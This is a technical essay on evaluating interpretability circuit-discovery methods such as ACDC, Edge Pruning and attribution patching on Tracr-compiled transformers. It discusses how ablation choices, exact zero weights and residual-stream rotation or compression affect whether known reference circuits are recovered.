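Passing the easy test raises confidence by two percentage points, and failing it lowers confidence by 33. Even passing four independent easy tests would bring confidence to only 58%, and tests on programs from the same compiler aren't independent, since whatever makes one program easy probably makes the others easy too.

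Some methods fail on compiled programs. HISP failed on both programs under zero ablation, even when scored on nodes, and nothing that Conmy and colleagues tried recovered either circuit under resample ablation. But developers usually choose the programs, the ablation and the settings themselves, already knowing the correct circuit, and they have little reason to publish a failure. An unreliable method is therefore more likely to end up with a published pass.

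Bhaskar and colleagues tuned Edge Pruning on the reversal program. They don't say how they could tell whether a run had removed too many edges or too few, but they had the correct circuit to compare it with, which someone studying a trained model doesn't have.

The penalty on circuit size can make a large difference on a trained model. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on the same sort of string-editing tasks and searched it for the circuit that copies a string. As they lowered the penalty from 0.01 to 0.000001, the circuit grew from about 2% of the activations to about 30%, and its faithfulness rose from 0.228 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. These figures don't show which circuit is the right one. Perfect recovery of the compiled copy program shows that the method can find a circuit when the penalty is suitable, but the user still has to find a suitable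 penalty.

Two methods can also tie on compiled programs and perform very differently on a trained model. ACDC and Edge Pruning both have perfect scores on the proportion and reversal programs under zero ablation. Bhaskar and colleagues compared them on GPT-2's name-completion task, using 200 varied examples and removing about 96.6% of the edges. ACDC's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92 from the full model, and Edge Pruning's had 0.25. KL divergence measures faithfulness, so this gap doesn't prove that Edge Pruning found more of the true circuit.

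The ablation method also differed. Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation on the compiled programs, but on GPT-2 and CodeLlama-13B, the largest model they studied, they replaced removed edges with activations from corrupted inputs. The version of Edge Pruning that passed the known-answer test is therefore not quite the version that produced their main results.

### Catching broken code

Defenders of compiled models can accept all of this and still argue that the test is worth running because it catches implementation errors. A sound discovery method can be coded incorrectly. The programmer might attach a mask to the wrong head, count layers from one instead of zero, or subtract two activations in the wrong order. On GPT-2, the faulty program would still return a plausible-looking circuit, and people might not notice the error.

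Bayes' rule supports this reply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new implementation contains a serious bug, that correct code recovers the compiled circuit 98% of the time, and that buggy code does so only 5% of the time. A pass lowers the probability of a bug from 20% to about 1%, and a failure raises it to about 92%. These numbers are invented as well, but the 5% figure for buggy code is plausible because it's hard to select exactly the right edges by accident. Even the simplified six-edge proportion graph has 64 subsets of edges, and only one is correct.

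A perfect score can therefore be strong evidence that a method's code is correct even when it is weak evidence for the idea behind the method. Edge Pruning's code is worth checking this way. The method gives every edge its own mask, so each component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, and the model can no longer add them all into one shared stream. Bhaskar and colleagues had to rewrite the transformer to store every component's output separately. That rewrite could have gone wrong in many ways, and exact recovery of a 15-edge circuit would be surprising if it had.

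The reassurance covers only the code that the test runs. Compiled models have no layer normalisation, so a mistake in handling it would go unnoticed. Zero ablation does not run the code that stores activations from corrupted inputs and swaps them in, which most work on trained models depends on. Repeating the test with resample ablation would run that code, but ACDC scored poorly on both programs that way. Before treating such a score as a sign of a bug, a developer would need to know whether the reference circuit is the right one for that ablation.

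## The view that the score depends on matching the ablation to the reference circuit

Miller and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores under resample ablation to the reference circuits rather than the algorithm. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but scored the results against the edges that matter under zero ablation, which are a different set. Miller and colleagues switched to reference circuits that suit resample ablation and made every method work on edges. ACDC, SP and HISP then recovered both compiled programs perfectly.

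### An edge that carries only positions

In the proportion program, the disagreement is about one of the six edges in the simplified graph. This edge carries the tokens' positions from the input to the head. The input also encodes which token is at each position, but the head has no weights that read this information.

Positions don't vary between inputs, so resampling the edge that carries them leaves the head's output unchanged. Zero ablation removes the positions and damages the output. The correct circuit therefore has four edges under zero ablation and three under resample ablation.

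Miller and colleagues' example pair shows the difference in numbers. The clean input y, x, z, x, w has the correct output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, and the corrupted input z, w, w, y, x has the output 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2. Ablating one edge at a time gives these mean squared errors, worked out by hand:

| Ablated edge | Resample | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| input to MLP | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| MLP to head | 0.130 | 0.154 |
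| head to output | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| input to head | 0 | 0.034 |
| MLP to output | 0 | 0 |
| input to output | 0 | 0 |

The first three edges form a single chain that carries token information. Resampling any of them makes the model give the corrupted input's answer. The five outputs are then off by 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.2, for a mean squared error of 0.130.

The 0.034 for the positional edge is based on the assumption that a head without positions attends equally to all six tokens, as in the earlier ACDC run. The way Tracr builds the head supports this assumption. The head computes its attention scores from positions, a constant, and a beginning-of-sequence marker, all of which come from the input. Setting the whole edge to zero makes every score zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights.

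The edge matters under zero ablation in every case here, but the exact error depends on the direction of attention and on which dimensions the experimenter zeroes. In a model with one-way attention, the head still couldn't see later tokens, and the error would be only about 0.010. If the experimenter zeroed only the position dimensions, the beginning-of-sequence token would keep its fallback score of 50, so the head would attend to that token alone and output zeros, for an error of 0.154.

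### How the mismatch lowers the AUC

With resample ablation, ACDC keeps the three token-carrying edges and discards the rest. If the reference circuit has four edges, those three and the positional edge, that result has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0. Neither the positional edge nor the two useless edges change the output under this ablation, so no positive threshold recovers the positional edge without also recovering the other two. Filling gaps in the curve pessimistically then gives an AUC of 0.75, although ACDC decided correctly about every edge for the ablation it used.

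The opposite mismatch doesn't lower the score in this example. With zero ablation, ACDC returns the four-edge circuit at thresholds below 0.034 and the three-edge circuit at thresholds between 0.034 and 0.120, because the positional edge matters less than the others. Some threshold therefore gives perfect recovery whichever reference circuit the experimenter chose, so an AUC of 1.0 under zero ablation doesn't prove that the reference circuit was the right one for that ablation.

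### Only two edges of the reversal program remain

The choice of ablation matters much more for reversal. AutoCircuit lists ten edges for zero ablation, and only two of them are in its reference circuit for resample ablation: the edge that carries the tokens to the last head's value input, and the edge from that head to the output.

The other eight edges help work out where each token should go. They carry the length of the list, the positions, and the opposite index that the program calculates from them. Miller and colleagues' example pair is 1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 1, 0, 0, 1, 2. Both lists have five tokens, so in both the first output comes from the fifth token, the second from the fourth, and so on. Overwriting the activations on these edges with the other list's therefore changes nothing.

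A researcher who saw only the two-edge circuit would learn that the last head moves tokens to the output, but not how the model selects which token to move. Most of the program finds the length and subtracts the position from it.

Which edges belong in the circuit depends on the corrupted inputs as well as the type of ablation, so the experimenter has to specify both. Suppose the experimenter could pair the five-token list with a four-token one. Overwriting the length with 4 would shift every opposite index by one, and the model would begin its answer with the fourth token instead of the fifth. The edges that carry the length would then belong in the circuit under resample ablation too.

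### What the matched scores add

For SP and HISP, Miller and colleagues changed both the reference circuit and the methods themselves, giving SP a mask and HISP a score for each edge. A new reference circuit alone wouldn't have been enough, because the node-based versions still couldn't drop an edge between two nodes they kept. ACDC already worked on edges, so the explanation for its score needs only the new reference circuit.

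ACDC's perfect score is also the least surprising of the three. AutoCircuit defines the reference circuit for resample ablation as the edges that must stay when resample ablation removes the rest. ACDC applies practically the same definition, since it removes edges and checks whether the output changes. With so few edges and no duplicate mechanisms, a correct implementation could hardly fail. The test therefore mainly checks the code, though it isn't completely circular, because Miller and colleagues worked out the positional edge's role by inspecting the RASP program rather than by running ACDC.

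The result for HISP is more informative. HISP multiplies a gradient by a difference in activations instead of running the ablation. On the positional edge, the position dimensions have a gradient but no difference in activations, while the token dimensions have a difference but no gradient. Every product is zero, so HISP correctly scores the edge zero. Its earlier scores of 0.679 and 0.577 on edges therefore don't show that a first-order estimate can't rank the edges of these programs.

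On reversal, however, the matched reference circuit leaves out the part that should be hardest for HISP to score correctly, the last head's query, where the gradient is almost zero. The query matters under zero ablation, and HISP could easily miss it, but it doesn't matter under resample ablation with lists of equal length, so HISP's low score for it is correct. The two remaining edges pass tokens through a fixed attention pattern, where the output changes in proportion to the input and a gradient works well. HISP's perfect score on reversal is therefore not evidence that it can handle a head whose attention has to change.

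### The conflict over randomised positions

Miller and colleagues' explanation assumes that positions were the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, but Conmy and colleagues say they randomised positions in the corrupted inputs. If they did this in the runs that produced their published AUCs, the positional edge should have mattered under resample ablation too.

Suppose the corrupted input labels its five positions in reverse order. Resampling the edge from the input to the head would then make the head average over the current and *later* tokens of y, x, z, x, w. It would output 0.4, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0, for a mean squared error of 0.064. ACDC would keep the edge at any threshold below that, and the four-edge reference circuit would be correct for resample ablation as well as zero ablation.

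For reversal, the two accounts predict different scores. Assume that ACDC keeps every edge that affects the output and no others, and that the lists are all the same length. With ordinary positions, it would find two of AutoCircuit's ten edges, and the pessimistic curve would give an AUC of 0.2. With shuffled positions, it should find six, adding the edge that brings positions to the second MLP, the two edges that carry the opposite index from that MLP to the last head's query, and the edge that brings positions to the last head's key. ACDC would still miss the four edges involved in finding the length, because shuffling positions doesn't change the length, so the AUC would be about 0.6.

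Conmy and colleagues published a score of 0.200 for ACDC. Their reference circuit has 15 edges rather than ten, so the comparison is only approximate, though three edges out of 15 would also give exactly 0.200. On the proportion program, ACDC's published score is 0.679. Randomised positions should have produced 1.0, while ordinary positions give 0.75 in the six-edge graph. Conmy and colleagues used a finer graph, which could account for the gap from 0.75, but a score this far below 1.0 is harder to explain if the positions really were randomised.

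The published scores therefore fit Miller and colleagues' account better than Conmy and colleagues' description of their own setup. One possible explanation is that Conmy and colleagues randomised positions only in the neuron-level runs, which used separate software and recovered everything with resample ablation. However, their appendix covers both sets of runs and doesn't limit the randomisation to either. A bug may also have prevented the randomisation from reaching the relevant edges.

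The documentation of the two codebases doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. The front page of *Automatic Circuit Discovery* explains how to launch the experiments but not how the code builds corrupted positions. AutoCircuit's documentation gives the two reference circuits for reversal and assumes inputs of a fixed length, but this is evidence about Miller and colleagues' runs rather than the original ones. Miller and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy for helping them understand and reproduce his work, so it's less likely that they misread his setup. A direct test would be to rerun the original experiment with and without randomised positions and see which version gives 0.200.

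Even if the original runs did use randomised positions, Miller and colleagues' own experiment would still be valid, because the two kinds of ablation do require different edges with ordinary positions. But their explanation of why Conmy and colleagues' scores were so low would be wrong.

### Whether a circuit exists before someone names the ablation

Miller and colleagues generalize from these small models, arguing that a set of inputs alone doesn't define an optimal circuit, because the ablation helps to determine the task. In the proportion program, the experimenter has to decide whether the task includes working out positions. The four-edge circuit is correct if it does, and the three-edge circuit is correct otherwise.

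They apply the same reasoning to GPT-2's name-completion task. To complete the sentence about John and Mary, the model has to recognise that a name should come next and choose the right one. A circuit found with zero ablation would include the mechanism for the first step. Since a name comes next in all the similar sentences, mean ablation over them would leave that mechanism's output intact and isolate the choice between names.

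One can accept all of this and still deny that circuits are undefined in any troubling sense. On this view, the question was ambiguous, and once it is clear enough, only one kind of ablation answers it. Zero ablation shows which components would be needed to rebuild a behaviour from scratch, while resample ablation shows which components make the answer to one list differ from the answer to another. "The circuit for computing proportions" is an incomplete description, just as "the distance to Paris" is incomplete without a starting point, but that doesn't make circuits arbitrary. This view is compatible with what Miller and colleagues argue and differs mostly in emphasis, since they too ask researchers to say exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform.

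The reply works well for choosing between zero and resample ablation, but less well for choosing between mean and resample ablation, because both of these remove what varies between inputs. In the proportion example, mean ablation over the two inputs moves the output only halfway towards the corrupted answer. Ablating a token-carrying edge then produces an error of 0.033, a quarter of the 0.130 that resample ablation produces. Both methods rank the same three edges above the rest, but with a threshold of 0.1, ACDC would keep all three under resample ablation and return an empty circuit under mean ablation. The question "which components carry what differs between inputs?" gives no basis for preferring either result.

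Resample ablation can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removes the information needed for the right one. Miller and colleagues show this with a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, on the task of predicting whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, its accuracy was about a third, the same as random guessing. When they resample-ablated it using prompts about athletes in other sports, its accuracy was 0%.

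Specifying a mean ablation also requires saying what is averaged. If the average is taken separately at each position, the positional edge in the proportion model still carries the right positions. If the average also runs over all positions, every token gets the same positional value, so the head can't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones and the edge matters again. In GPT-2, averaging over ordinary text instead of similar name-completion sentences would likewise remove the information that a name comes next.

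Miller and colleagues count six choices that together specify an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to write in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean activations in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

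In a comparison of seven earlier circuit studies, no two made all six methodological choices the same way. A clear research question would settle some of these choices, but probably not all. For the rest, a researcher can at least check whether the circuit still holds when the method changes.

### Whether a known program is still ground truth

If the correct circuit changes with the ablation, a known program may seem never to have been the ground truth that Lindner and colleagues intended.

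An obvious defence is to take the reference circuit from the program itself. The line that computes `frac_prevs` uses both `is_x` and `indices`, so the edge that carries positions belongs in the circuit whatever an ablation shows. This favours the four-edge circuit and makes resample ablation seem to miss part of it.

But zero ablation doesn't always match the program either. To find the length of the list, the reversal program compares tokens with tokens under a condition that is always true. Read literally, this step depends on the tokens, so the circuit should include the edges to the first head's query and key. The reference circuit for zero ablation leaves them out. Few people would want those edges in the circuit, since the comparison has no effect on anything. Leaving them out, though, means the program's text is no longer the only standard for what belongs in the circuit.

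The program and the weights do determine what each edge carries and what each component does with it. That is enough to work out which edges matter under a fully specified ablation, as the table for the proportion program does. The correct circuit can differ between ablations, but each experiment has a definite answer that doesn't depend on the discovery algorithm being tested. In a trained model, an experimenter can measure whether ablating an edge changes the output, but usually can't explain a score of zero by reading the weights. In the compiled model, the explanation is clear for the positional edge, which scores zero under resample ablation because positions don't vary, even though the model uses them.

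This also allows a stricter test than a single AUC. A developer can run the same method on the proportion model once with zero ablation and once with resample ablation, using a low threshold and ordinary positions in the corrupted inputs. The positional edge should appear in the circuit only under zero ablation, while the three token-carrying edges should appear in both runs. If both runs return the same circuit, the method's ablation code probably doesn't do what the developer thinks it does.

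## The view that compiled models are too easy, and the part played by exact zeros

While Miller and colleagues questioned the reference circuits, Gupta and colleagues object to the models themselves. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, no two of its variables share a direction in the residual stream, and the task uses only a small part of the model. They call this a concrete threat to any evaluation on compiled models, because developers can't use such unrealistic networks to tune a method for realistic ones. The compressed models that Lindner and colleagues trained address only part of this objection, because compression changes how the residual stream stores variables but leaves the all-zero components in place.

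On a compiled model, every off-circuit edge of this kind scores exactly zero, so a method can recover the circuit perfectly just by scoring every true edge above zero.

### How the weights compare with trained ones

Gupta and colleagues built semi-synthetic models, which they trained by gradient descent to implement the circuit of a compiled model. For the proportion program, they compared the weights of one MLP matrix in three models: the compiled one, a semi-synthetic one, and one trained on the task in the ordinary way. They measured the KL divergence between each pair of weight histograms:

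| Models compared | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic and ordinarily trained | 0.16 |
| Compiled and ordinarily trained | 6.87 |
| Compiled and semi-synthetic | 9.83 |

The gap is large, although the exact figures depend on the histograms' bin width and cover a single program. A histogram also does not show where each weight sits, so shuffling the entries of the compiled matrix would break the program without changing its histogram. For circuit discovery, the positions of the zeros matter more than their number, because they determine which components can read one another's output.

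### Why an off-circuit edge scores exactly zero

Take an edge from one component, the writer, to a later one, the reader. The reader receives the sum of all earlier outputs and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. (An attention head has three such matrices, for its query, key and value.) Ablating the edge replaces the writer's output *o* with some other vector *o'*, so what the reader gets after the multiplication changes by

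```
W o' − W o = W (o' − o)
```

In a compiled model, the writer uses only the dimensions reserved for its own variable, so *o* and *o'* both lie in those dimensions, whether *o'* is a zero, an average or an activation from another input. If the reader's weights on those dimensions are all zero, the change is exactly zero. Rounding doesn't affect this, because zero times any finite number is still zero in floating-point arithmetic. The reader's output stays the same, and so does everything after it.

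For example, an experimenter could overwrite `is_x` with 0, 0.5 or 1,000 on the edge from the proportion model's MLP to the output and get the same answer, because the output layer doesn't read `is_x`. Idle layers also produce zeros, but because they write nothing for an ablation to remove.

The derivation also holds only if the model has no layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector according to its overall spread, so overwriting one writer's output changes the scale of everything else the reader receives. With layer normalisation, an edge could have an effect even if all its weights were zero.

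Training can make an off-circuit component nearly irrelevant, but unlike a zero weight, it doesn't guarantee that the component has no effect. To build their semi-synthetic models, Gupta and colleagues penalised off-circuit components whenever resampling them changed the output. In the semi-synthetic proportion model, resampling an off-circuit component changed at most 9% of outputs by 0.05 or more. Zero-ablating one such component changed 43%. A component can add a constant that resampling leaves in place but zero ablation removes. With a zero weight, neither intervention can change the output.

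Learned masks also benefit from exact zeros. The mask on an off-circuit edge doesn't affect the task error, so only the penalty on circuit size acts on it. Any positive penalty will close that mask given enough training steps, but the user still has to keep the penalty low enough that the masks on true edges stay open.

### ACDC at "any threshold"

Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC with zero ablation recovered the compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold τ above zero. Even a very small threshold works because removing an edge outside the circuit raises the error by exactly 0.

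There must be an upper limit, however, because ACDC keeps a true edge only if removing it raises the error by at least τ. The limits are easy to work out for the six-edge proportion graph and the input y, x, z, x, w, using zero ablation and summed squared error as before:

| Threshold τ | Edges ACDC keeps | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.17 | all four true edges | correct |
| 0.17 to 0.60 | input to MLP, MLP to head, head to output | 0.33 at every position |
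| 0.60 to 0.77 | MLP to head, head to output | 0 at every position |
| above 0.77 | none | 0 at every position |

In the third row, the circuit contains an MLP with no incoming edges. Averaging over a dataset would change these limits but not remove them, since even an empty circuit has a finite error. The claim is therefore true for any positive threshold below a limit set by the weakest true edge, and Conmy and colleagues may have meant only the thresholds they tried. Their AUC of 1.000 is unaffected, because it requires only one threshold that works.

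The lack of a lower limit on the threshold illustrates Gupta and colleagues' complaint about tuning. A developer who tries thresholds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000000001 on this model gets the same perfect circuit each time, so the experiment doesn't show which threshold to use on GPT-2.

### Removal order

Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected their results in only one case, a small trained transformer that continues repeated sequences.

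Off-circuit edges with zero weights can't cause this problem. The derivation assumed nothing about the rest of the graph, so it holds for every subgraph H that ACDC could have reached:

```
output of H without e  =  output of H
```

The test for such an edge *e* gives 0 whenever ACDC runs it, and discarding *e* leaves every other test unchanged, so ACDC could try these edges in any order and get the same result.

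The order of testing can still matter among the true edges if the threshold is too high. At τ = 0.65, ACDC tests the edge from the MLP to the head before the one from the input to the head, and ends up with the two edges in the third row of the table. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would discard the input-to-head edge first, for a rise of 0.17. Removing the MLP-to-head edge would then add only 0.60 instead of 0.77, so ACDC would discard that too, leaving a single edge. With τ below 0.17, it keeps every true edge in either order.

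### Trained models have no such gap

Ordinary training hardly ever leaves a weight at exactly zero, so almost every edge of a trained model has some effect, and the effects run from large to tiny without a break. Gupta and colleagues measured this on GPT-2's name-completion task. They resampled one component at a time over 10,000 examples and recorded how often the output changed:

| Components | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
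|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hand-traced circuit | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Outside it | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

These figures exclude the first MLP, which changed 99.9% of outputs but isn't classified as inside or outside the hand-traced circuit. Among the rest, no cutoff separates the circuit's components from those outside it. About a quarter of the circuit's components have effects of 0.8% or less, and a cutoff low enough to include them would also include roughly half of the components outside. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the hand-traced circuit, but the effects alone aren't enough to identify them.

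The threshold therefore matters much more here. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings and has 1,377 edges. With τ = 0.095 it kept 34 edges, close to the 37 in the hand-traced circuit. With τ = 0.005 it kept 258, and the KL divergence from the full model fell from 1.2 to 0.33. The lower threshold is better if circuits are judged by faithfulness to the full model, and the higher one is better if they are judged by agreement with the hand-traced circuit.

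The same difficulty arises with GPT-2's name-completion circuit. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the hand-traced circuit, but it missed the heads that make the correct name less likely. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 recovered some of those, but also added many heads that the hand-traced circuit doesn't contain.

Exact zeros make the compiled models' answer keys certain, which is a good reason to build a test with them. If off-circuit edges had small effects, somebody would have to choose a cutoff below which effects don't count, and the key would depend on that choice. But anyone who defends compiled models this way has to accept Gupta and colleagues' point, because choosing a cutoff is a large part of the work on a trained model, and a test that needs no cutoff can't measure how well a method chooses one.

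### Attribution patching and flat gradients

Attribution patching also gives a score of exactly zero to any edge whose signal the receiving component's weights map to zero, however large the gradients are further on. A true edge with a score of only a trillionth therefore ranks above all such edges, which is enough for the AUC because it depends only on the ranking. In a trained model, the same underestimate could rank a true edge below thousands of others.

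Scores this small arise from saturation, where a function has become so flat that a small change in its input barely alters its output. The softmax in the proportion model's head is an example. Suppose an experimenter gradually shrinks everything the head receives from the input by a factor *a*, from 1 down to 0. Both the query and the key shrink, so the attention scores shrink by *a*²:

| *a* | Score of a selected token | Score of the beginning-of-sequence token | Output |
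|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | correct |
| 0.9 | 81 | 40.5 | practically the same |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | off by a few millionths at most |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | clearly wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 at every position |

Zero ablation goes to the last row and raises the squared error by 0.17. Attribution patching measures the slope in the first row and extrapolates. Calculated by hand, the predicted effect is roughly 10⁻²⁰, assuming the metric has a usable gradient. In exact arithmetic, that is still enough for a perfect ranking. A computer's rounding errors would be much larger than this, but they might still leave the ranking intact. If the method takes absolute values, as HISP does, any rounding error lifts the edge above competitors that score exactly zero.

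A true edge would tie with the off-circuit edges only if its own score were exactly zero, which can happen in several ways:

- The metric is at its minimum, as KL divergence is before any ablation, and every edge in the model scores zero.
- Every route from the edge to the output passes through ReLU neurons that are switched off. A ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input, so its slope there is exactly 0. Suppose such a neuron recognises "x". At a position holding "y", the gradient predicts no effect from swapping in an "x", although the swap would change the answer. The edge still gets a score if other positions hold an "x".
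- The softmax is so one-sided that the computer rounds its slope to zero. In the reversal program's last head, each unselected token has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic can barely represent such a number, and some processors replace it with zero.
- Positive and negative effects cancel exactly over the dataset, if the method doesn't take absolute values.

A variant called integrated gradients reduces the problem by measuring the slope at several points between the clean and the ablated activation. In the table above, some of those points would fall where the output is changing. Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their semi-synthetic models. They suggest this is one reason subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching did worse than ACDC on those models, while the integrated version still performed well.

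### A reference circuit defined by zeros

Exact zeros can help define the correct circuit against which a method is scored. O'Neill and Bui scored their autoencoder method on the query, key and value parts of each head in four compiled models. They counted a part as in the circuit if it made a "non-trivial write" to the residual stream, meaning its output wasn't zero. In an ordinary trained model, practically every head writes something, so by this definition the circuit for any task would include practically the whole model.

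O'Neill and Bui also used the zeros to construct their negative examples. Because a compiled model does nothing except its task, no input switches the circuit off, so they altered the activations directly. They set a head's query, key or value vector to zero if the corresponding matrix contained a non-zero weight, and added random noise to the vector if the matrix was all zeros.

The method counts features that occur only in positive examples. A working part should have many of these, because it produces varied vectors on the positive examples and only zeros on the negative ones. An idle part can have at most one, because it produces only zeros on the positive examples and noise on the negative ones. The weights that determine the answer key therefore also determine the difference that the method has to detect.

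O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that good performance is expected on such a simple task. Their AUC of 1.0 on all four programs shows that counting features works when the difference is this stark, but it is weak evidence that the method can find a circuit from a model's behaviour on real inputs. The result is also less independent of zero ablation than it seemed, because writing zeros into the working parts of a head is a form of zero ablation.

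### Forcing zeros on a trained language model

If exact zeros make circuits easier to find, they should help in trained models too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI came close to testing this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and at every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

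They then searched for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their graph is much finer than one of heads and MLPs. Its nodes are individual neurons and channels, and each edge is a single non-zero weight, so the search never includes zero weights. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes, froze the masked nodes at their average activation, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance.

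These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with a similar training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

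This supports the idea that zeros help, with two reservations. The 16-fold difference is in circuit size, and correctness can't be checked because these models have no reference circuit. Besides removing edges, sparse training lets each neuron read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the zeros from the benefit of keeping concepts apart.

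Even with so many zeros, the model has non-zero weights outside the circuit. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 also have non-zero weights and presumably serve other purposes, so ablating them could have small effects on this task. Gao and colleagues report that their search left in a few nodes with negligible influence, which they removed by hand in the three circuits they studied closely. Each of those circuits took about a day of a researcher's time. A compiled model has only one task, so it has far fewer non-zero weights outside the circuit.

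A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), suggests that the benefit of weight sparsity goes beyond having fewer weights to explain. When weights are examined one at a time, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models appear to have their own explanation, which isn't true of the dense models used for comparison.

Making the weights sparser also makes a model of a given size less capable. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Discovery methods will therefore still need to work on dense models, where they can't rely on off-circuit edges scoring zero.

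## Whether it matters that each variable has its own directions

Gupta and colleagues object partly because no two variables in a compiled model overlap. This orthogonality is easy to confuse with Tracr's one-hot coding, which aligns variables with the coordinate axes. Lindner and colleagues mention the two together when they warn that interpretability tools might exploit them. But one-hot coding barely helps a method that searches for edges between whole components.

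### Rotating the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating a compiled model's basis to make the model harder to read. The method multiplies everything that components write to the stream, and the input embeddings, by a rotation matrix R, which turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. It then multiplies the weight matrix W of every component that reads from the stream by Rᵀ. This undoes the rotation because RᵀR is the identity, so each component receives what it received before and the model gives the same answers.

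The effect of ablating an edge is unchanged too. If the writer's original output is *o* and the replacement is *o'*, the reader's input changes by

```
(W Rᵀ)(R o' − R o) = W (o' − o)
```

The right-hand side is the change in the unrotated model. For resample ablation, *o'* is the output on a corrupted input, and the rotated model produces the rotated version of that output. For zero ablation, *o'* is zero, and rotating zero gives zero. Ablating any edge therefore has the same effect in both models, whether or not the edge belongs to the circuit.

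Yet the weights look very different after a typical rotation. In the proportion model, for example, the W_OV matrix goes from one non-zero entry to 196. A histogram of the rotated weights might look more like a trained model's, but the circuit would be no harder for an edge-level method to find.

Methods that search single dimensions do notice the rotation. Take just the two computed dimensions of the proportion model, at a position where `is_x` is 1 and `frac_prevs` is 0.5, and rotate them by 45 degrees. The table gives the model's output at that position when an experimenter zeroes one thing just before the output layer:

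| What the experimenter zeroes | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP-to-output edge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head-to-output edge | 0 | 0 |
| First dimension | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second dimension | 0 | −0.25 |

Only the second dimension matters to the output layer in the original model, but both matter in the rotated model because each holds a mixture of the two variables. ACDC's fine-grained run on the proportion program used a graph with a node for each dimension of the stream. In a rotated model, there would have been no small set of dimensions for it to find. Rotating the stream doesn't change the activations of the neurons inside an MLP, so a method that searches only those neurons would get the same result.

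Rotating the model shouldn't change the results of edge-level methods, except through rounding error. In the rotated model, an off-circuit edge's effect is a sum of positive and negative terms that should cancel but may leave a remainder of around 10⁻⁸. This would hardly affect ACDC, since any sensible threshold is far higher. It could affect attribution patching, whose estimate for the proportion program's positional edge under zero ablation is only about 10⁻²⁰. That estimate ranks above an exact zero but below a rounding error, so a rotation could spoil the method's perfect ranking without changing the algorithm the model runs.

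It's also unclear whether a fully rotated model is more realistic. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates of a trained transformer's residual stream do have special significance, although in theory they shouldn't. This is probably because of Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension, according to the paper. Trained models thus seem to be somewhat aligned with the axes, though far less than Tracr models, in which each dimension has its own label.

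The derivation also works with any invertible matrix M in place of R, even one that doesn't preserve angles, as long as the readers apply M's inverse. M could leave two variables' directions only ten degrees apart, and every edge would still have its original effect, because each reader's weights would cancel the variables it doesn't use. So right angles aren't strictly necessary. Edge-level methods rely on every reader being able to cancel the variables it doesn't need, which becomes difficult when there are more variables than dimensions.

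### How Tracr compresses a model

Lindner and colleagues created that shortage of dimensions deliberately. They took a compiled model with a D-dimensional residual stream and learned a single matrix P that compresses the stream to a smaller number of dimensions, *d*. The model multiplies each component's output by P before adding it to the stream, and multiplies what each component reads by Pᵀ, which expands it back to D dimensions. A component that would have received the vector *x* now receives PᵀP *x*.

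If PᵀP were the identity, nothing would change. A rotation, where *d* equals D, meets this condition exactly, but a projection to fewer dimensions can't. The components that read from the residual stream also can't compensate for the overlap as they could with M, because reading and writing use the same matrix and Lindner and colleagues froze every other weight.

Lindner and colleagues trained the matrix P by gradient descent on the sum of two losses. The output loss penalises differences between the two models' answers, and the layer loss is the squared difference between their layer outputs, summed over layers. The layer loss is meant to keep the compressed model on the original algorithm, since it might otherwise compute the right answers in a different way. Training took 300,000 steps and between one and four hours on two CPU cores. Learning a separate matrix for each layer, or letting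 other weights change, might have produced more realistic models. They used a single matrix for simplicity, and more freedom would have weakened the guarantee that the model still ran the original program.

The proportion model shrank from 14 dimensions to six with practically no loss of performance, and got worse below six. To see what the compression had done, Lindner and colleagues examined PᵀP for a version with eight dimensions:

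- The variables the task depends on, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for the token "x", mostly kept separate dimensions.
- P discarded the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which make no difference to the answer.
- The dimensions that encode positions overlapped. Only one of them is active at a time, so they seldom get in each other's way.
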